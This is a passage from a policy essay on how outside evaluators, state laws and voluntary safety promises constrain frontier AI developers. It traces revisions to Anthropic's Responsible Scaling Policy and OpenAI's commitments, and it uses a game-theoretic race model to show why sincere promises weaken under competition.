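Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This may bring evaluators into companies that wouldn't otherwise have invited them. But as Anthropic describes it, the accord asks each company to find a partner, so the company still chooses who that partner is.

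State laws are firmer but mostly concern what companies must disclose. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Neither law requires an outside audit or permission to launch a model, so the public in both states depends on what companies report about themselves and what whistleblowers add.

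Illinois goes further with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster described as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. Their value will depend a good deal on who picks the auditors and who pays them. If the developers do both, as companies do for their financial audits, Illinois will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. A year is also a long time between audits, since a company may release several models in that time.

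Amodei has proposed that federal law require both audits and embedded evaluators. This would settle whether a company could remove its evaluators, but not who would choose them.

### The weaknesses of outsiders

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not one, because it has too few people, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke, and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some AI company employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit.

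The point about authority is correct, but the one about social ties is harder to judge. In Moore and colleagues' experiments, a few minutes of friendly conversation made no clear difference, but years of shared offices and friendships are very different. Those experiments also suggest that it matters whom an examiner thinks she is working for, and METR works for the public in a way that Accenture doesn't. Gyges goes too far in saying that the plan looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight. A company attempting that would be unlikely to invite in an organisation that had criticised its risk report four months earlier.

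Evaluators can also come to see things the company's way after they start work, which is called capture. Amodei compares evaluators with bank supervisors, who face the same risk. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed how the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had supervised banks before the financial crisis, and found that its staff had been too deferential to them. Those supervisors had legal powers and government salaries, so neither fully protects against capture. Moving evaluators between companies might help, but Gujarat's audits were worthless even though auditors could work for the same company for only three years.

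Capture can also happen slowly and in public. Moore and colleagues, writing on moral seduction, argue that this is partly why conflicts of interest in auditing last so long. A scandal creates pressure for reform, but the industry stays interested after most people have stopped paying attention. The Hugging Face incident brought AI companies more scrutiny than they had ever had, but they will still be lobbying over the details of audits when few other people remember it.

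The shortage of experts makes these problems worse. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, while Anthropic alone employs thousands of people. Access doesn't help an evaluator who can't tell which of ten thousand internal documents matters. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The people best able to examine a frontier model are often those who could earn a fortune by building one, and an evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year already has a stake in its success.

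Companies have real secrets to protect, and publishing everything could speed up the race that worries the evaluators. A partial answer, based on the Gujarat example, is to have a second team, chosen by somebody else, see the same unredacted evidence and write down its conclusions before reading the first team's. The secrets would stay private, but the public would learn whether two teams without a stake in the company had reached the same conclusions.

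Finally, outsiders have interests of their own. A nonprofit that depends on donors who worry about AI may find it easier to raise money after an alarming report than after a dull one. It may also soften a report to keep its access to AI companies. These pressures push in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Politicians may want to please voters who dislike data centers.

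A person who has spent ten years warning about AI would like to have been right, so she may interpret an ambiguous test result as wishfully as the person who built the model. This is a reason to choose evaluators who start with different views about the danger.

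## Safety promises made in advance

However well a company chooses its evaluators, its leaders will sometimes have to act on an ambiguous result when a launch is close and rivals are catching up. A leader who expects this pressure to distort her judgement can set the rule before she knows what she would give up by following it. Economists and philosophers call this precommitment. Their usual example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to tighten the ropes if he begged them to let him go.

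In a 2010 paper, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman tested a more ordinary version on smokers in the Philippines. Smokers could put money in a bank account for six months. They got it back if a urine test then showed no nicotine. Otherwise, the bank gave it to charity. Only 11% of the smokers offered this account accepted, but the offered group as a whole was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who weren't offered it. If the offer helped only those who accepted, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points (3 ÷ 0.11).

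The bank account had four features that make a promise hard to escape:

1. An observable trigger. The smoker couldn't argue with the urine test.
2. A stated response. Everyone knew what would happen to the money.
3. A cost for breaking the promise, in this case the smoker's own savings.
4. Someone else's consent to any change. The bank held the money, so the smoker couldn't take it back after a bad week.

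In their safety promises, AI companies have usually named some kind of trigger and response, but they have rarely accepted a penalty for breaking them or given outsiders a say in changing them.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's own board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

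An earlier understanding was less clear. According to a critic of Anthropic, two early investors came away from talks with Amodei believing that the company wouldn't push the frontier of AI capabilities. Some employees later said this had been a priority at the time, but never an explicit commitment. Without a written version, nobody could show who was right.

In October 2024 Anthropic admitted some small failures to follow the policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, because rushing made the tests worse. The reason is sensible, but the company was still doubling a deadline it had missed. The same revision made the policy stricter in one respect, by requiring Anthropic to argue that a model was well short of a dangerous threshold instead of relying on tests it had specified in advance.

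This stricter requirement soon created extra work for Anthropic. By May 2025 the company could no longer make a strong case that its newest model wouldn't help amateurs build biological weapons. It therefore turned on stricter safeguards, including programs that block dangerous requests and answers, although it wasn't sure that the model had passed the threshold. An employee who later led a rewrite of the policy thinks the company wouldn't have managed this without a policy of this kind, because the work needed help from busy people in many departments. This is probably the best example of an AI company's advance promise working as intended.

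However, eight days before turning on the safeguards, Anthropic relaxed the security standard that came with them, so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. The company said the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from employees stealing a model. That may be right, but the timing was convenient for the company because the standard was about to take effect.

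### The end of the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model was far enough below the policy's thresholds or had the required safeguards. Anthropic replaced this rule on 24 February 2026. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the stricter measures.

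Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it must wait until it can do at least as well. The trigger now depends on competitors as well as on Anthropic's own model, and Anthropic admits that it often won't have enough information to tell whether it has been met. Neither situation seems likely to arise soon, given how close the leading companies are to each other and how much they disagree about safety.

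Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had moved slowly. One company might also be unable to meet the highest standards on its own, and Anthropic cited a RAND report's description of the strictest level of security as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. The company also blamed "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

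Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, was less charitable, calling the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. One of them said employees had told him the policy might change as they learned more, but never that it depended on what competitors did. The employee who led the rewrite replied to such complaints that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to keep them.

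This employee's account also shows that Anthropic dropped the rule when it could see that the rule would soon constrain it. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would pass the next thresholds within two years. The employee saw no way to protect models against theft by states in that time without pausing, perhaps for years, and thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to pause alone.

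The employee also thought the old rule put distorting pressure on the company's risk assessments. This is a serious objection to strict promises. If the company must halt when a model passes a threshold, everyone who assesses the model has a reason to hope it hasn't passed. A strict promise may just move the motivated reasoning to the judgment of whether the threshold has been passed.

### Passing a threshold in 2026

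One of these thresholds concerned AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the current version of this threshold, which requires AI to have roughly doubled the pace of progress. Under the old policy, people generally understood that passing a similar threshold would require security against state-backed thieves. Under the new one, Anthropic doesn't have to pause, but it plans ambitious security research, fuller records of its AI development, checks on its models' alignment and outside review of its risk reports.

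Anthropic had narrowed this threshold on 8 July. Under the new version, AI that greatly sped up research would not cross the threshold if other things slowed progress enough to keep the overall pace the same. METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations lean against this. In November Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A company determined to avoid the trigger would have waited for more evidence, so the November decision weakens the suspicion raised by the timing of the July change.

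Anthropic has since made a real sacrifice that its policy didn't require. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed the main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company paused the general release of new advanced models.

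If Anthropic's closest rival was three months behind, a six-week delay would use up about half of its lead. This counts against the most cynical view of the company, especially since Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) had taken its October filing to mean that it wouldn't slow down alone. But Amodei describes these as first steps that he hopes to formalise over time. Until he does, the company can easily shorten or extend the delay.

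### Two promises at OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work more closely into its other research. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to getting the 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

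The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, the same amount would be about 2% of the total after two years (20% ÷ 9). OpenAI also hadn't said how much the team should get each year or who would check. A manager could therefore refuse one request after another while sincerely believing that the company would catch up later.

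OpenAI's other promise is its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its models need before release. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that its own safeguards would prevent less harm once such a release had made the world more dangerous. This can be true, because refusing to give dangerous instructions achieves little if anyone can get the same ones from a rival's model.

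OpenAI attached conditions to the clause. It must confirm that the rival has created the new risk, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Critics saw the clause as an invitation to a race to the bottom, and the conditions only partly prevent one. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they were barely stronger than a careless rival's and still meet the last condition. It would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

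The same revision dropped persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks and left it to OpenAI's other policies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the company had also stopped promising to test versions of its models given extra training for particular tasks. He accepted that people could disagree about whether those tests were necessary, but thought OpenAI should have said more clearly that it was backing away from them. The revision also made the framework stricter by asking for reports on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

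### What the revisions prove

Changing a rule isn't evidence of bad faith, because a safety policy written in 2023 rests on the guesses of people who had never seen the models of 2026. But if people revise rules because they have learned something, some of the changes should make the rules stricter, even when that is against their interests. Revisions driven by what people want should mostly loosen rules that are about to get in their way.

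Anthropic lists every revision of its policy, which makes it possible to count. The classification below is partly a matter of judgement.

| Revision | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three; fewer fixed test requirements | Company must argue that a model is far from each threshold; new threshold for AI research |
| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for weapons programmes run by states |
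| May 2025 | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | None |
| February 2026 | Promise to pause depends on competitors | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases |
| Early April 2026 | Mostly clarification | Mostly clarification |
| Late April 2026 | None | Trust can request outside review and must approve the reviewers |
| May 2026 | Direction unclear | Direction unclear |
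| July 2026 | Narrower threshold for AI research; fewer staff see full risk reports | Company must disclose when it has redacted a public report |

Of the eight revisions, five loosened something and five made something stricter; some did both. Most of the stricter rules concern what Anthropic must write down and who must see it, while the biggest loosening removed its main reason to stop. Only the stricter burden of proof from October 2024 clearly went on to make a launch more expensive. The even split is therefore weaker evidence of honest learning than it first appears.

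Anthropic has also replaced some firm promises with public goals on which it grades itself. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of them, an automated way of finding holes in its bioweapons safeguards, almost three months early. Goals like this can evidently lead to useful work, but this one didn't require Anthropic to hold back a product, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would meet one that did.

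A rough calculation shows how little such a short record can prove. Suppose that when a rule starts to hurt, an honest company loosens or drops it half of the time, and a motivated company does so 90% of the time. Anthropic's rule about insiders, its promise to pause and OpenAI's promise of computing power all went this way. If the odds were even beforehand, the odds that motive is at work are now

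(0.9 ÷ 0.5)³ ≈ 5.8

to 1, or 85%. But Anthropic kept its promise in May 2025, when it turned on the costly safeguards. A motivated company would have done this only 10% of the time and an honest one half of the time, so the odds fall to

5.8 × (0.1 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 1.2

to 1, or 54%. One promise kept nearly cancels three that weren't. The calculation also treats two companies as one and assumes that the cases are independent, which they aren't.

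Competition really did change, too. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and says they will have to outpace competitors to earn it back. If even an honest company would loosen a costly rule 80% of the time in such a market, the chance that motive played a part, given the same four cases, would be only 42%. Outsiders would learn much more if a company tightened a rule just before a launch that the new rule would delay.

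### Why a race weakens sincere promises

A promise can fail even if nobody deceives themselves. In a 2026 working paper, "The AGI Race and Existential Risk", Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled firms racing to build AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, explains the model. Each firm believes that being first is enormously valuable. Advanced AI might cause a catastrophe that would hurt every firm, whichever one caused it. Each firm has to divide its resources between speed and safety.

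They found that each firm spends a larger share on speed as more firms enter, so AI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A simpler model with invented numbers shows why. Suppose two firms race, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of their total spending on speed. The chance of catastrophe is the fraction of the winner's own resources that it spent on speed. The winner gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, and each firm loses 100 if there is one.

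If each firm does the best it can given what the other does, both spend 20% on speed. Each firm then expects

0.5 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20

With four firms, each spends 27% on speed and expects about −9, so they would all prefer that nobody built the technology. But a firm that dropped out would expect −25, because it could no longer win and the other three would still run a 25% risk of catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise find that firms may keep racing after the race's value to them has become negative. A leader could therefore sincerely warn about AI while racing to build it.

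They also find that a firm can make everyone better off by promising to go slower, if its competitors believe the promise. In the two-firm example, if one firm promises to spend only 10% on speed, its rival can slow down a little as well.

| | Promiser's speed | Rival's speed | Risk | Promiser expects | Rival expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Promise kept | 10% | 15% | 13% | 22 | 38 |
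| Promise broken after rival slows | 18% | 15% | 17% | 27 | 22 |
| Law holds both to 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 35 | 35 |

The promise helps both firms, but once the rival has slowed down, the promiser can get 27 instead of 22 by speeding up again. The leader may have made the promise sincerely, but when the time comes to keep it, she will have a strong reason to find that circumstances have changed. A rival who foresees this won't slow down, and both firms will get 20 again. So a promise that a company can easily amend may fail to influence its competitors even before the company amends it.

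The last row shows why a company might ask for regulation while racing. It gains more from a rule that binds everyone than from restraining only itself, so Bueno de Mesquita warns against reading such requests as purely public-spirited. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports an apparent example, in which Amodei called for slower development in the same weeks that METR found Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. The timing alone doesn't reveal his motive.

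The Chicago researchers favour policies that limit the number of competitors while giving those that remain enough resources for both safety and progress. They warn that restricting computing power can backfire when only a few firms compete, since a restricted firm may cut safety work too. The cap that Larsen and Dean propose avoids some of this problem because it limits the share of computing power that companies use to make models more capable, not the total. The researchers also see a case for a public project that puts safety before speed and encourages private firms to be more careful.

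These policies have drawbacks that a model of speed and safety leaves out. If there were fewer companies, the people who run them would have more power, and a public project could become one more competitor if the government decided it had to win. The results also depend on the prize for coming first. If several companies can earn good profits with similar AI models, as they do today, coming second is less of a disaster for them and they feel less pressure to hurry.

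### Rules that a company can't change alone

Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This gives some protection against one person's wishful thinking, but everyone involved is part of the company's own governance. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as showing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust.

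One clause goes further and requires both the board and the trust to explicitly approve Anthropic's risk report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger because other companies' models are risky too. This "somebody will build it anyway" argument is convenient for a company in a race, so it makes sense to require more people's consent when someone uses it. The trust can still accept a bad argument, but the chief executive can't accept it alone.

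An agreement among rivals would give each company a say over the others' attempts to weaken it. Someone would still need to check compliance, because in the example, a firm that secretly broke a 10% limit could expect 38 instead of 35. American competition law makes companies wary of agreeing to hold back their products, so they might need the government's help even if they all wanted a deal.

A law can supply both the checks and the penalties, and a company can't repeal it when earnings fall. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. But existing state laws mostly leave companies to write their own safety frameworks. Anthropic also keeps its legal compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking the policy wouldn't necessarily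 break the law.

Laws are also slow to change, which is a problem when nobody knows exactly where the danger starts. Anthropic redefined its threshold for AI research twice between April and July 2026, and a legislature could hardly have kept up. A law could instead specify who must approve changes to a company's safety rules. For example, a company might be free to tighten them at any time but need an outside body's approval to loosen them. The outside body would sometimes be too cautious and keep a useless rule in force. But the company would have to make its case before a launch, to people who didn't need the launch to happen.
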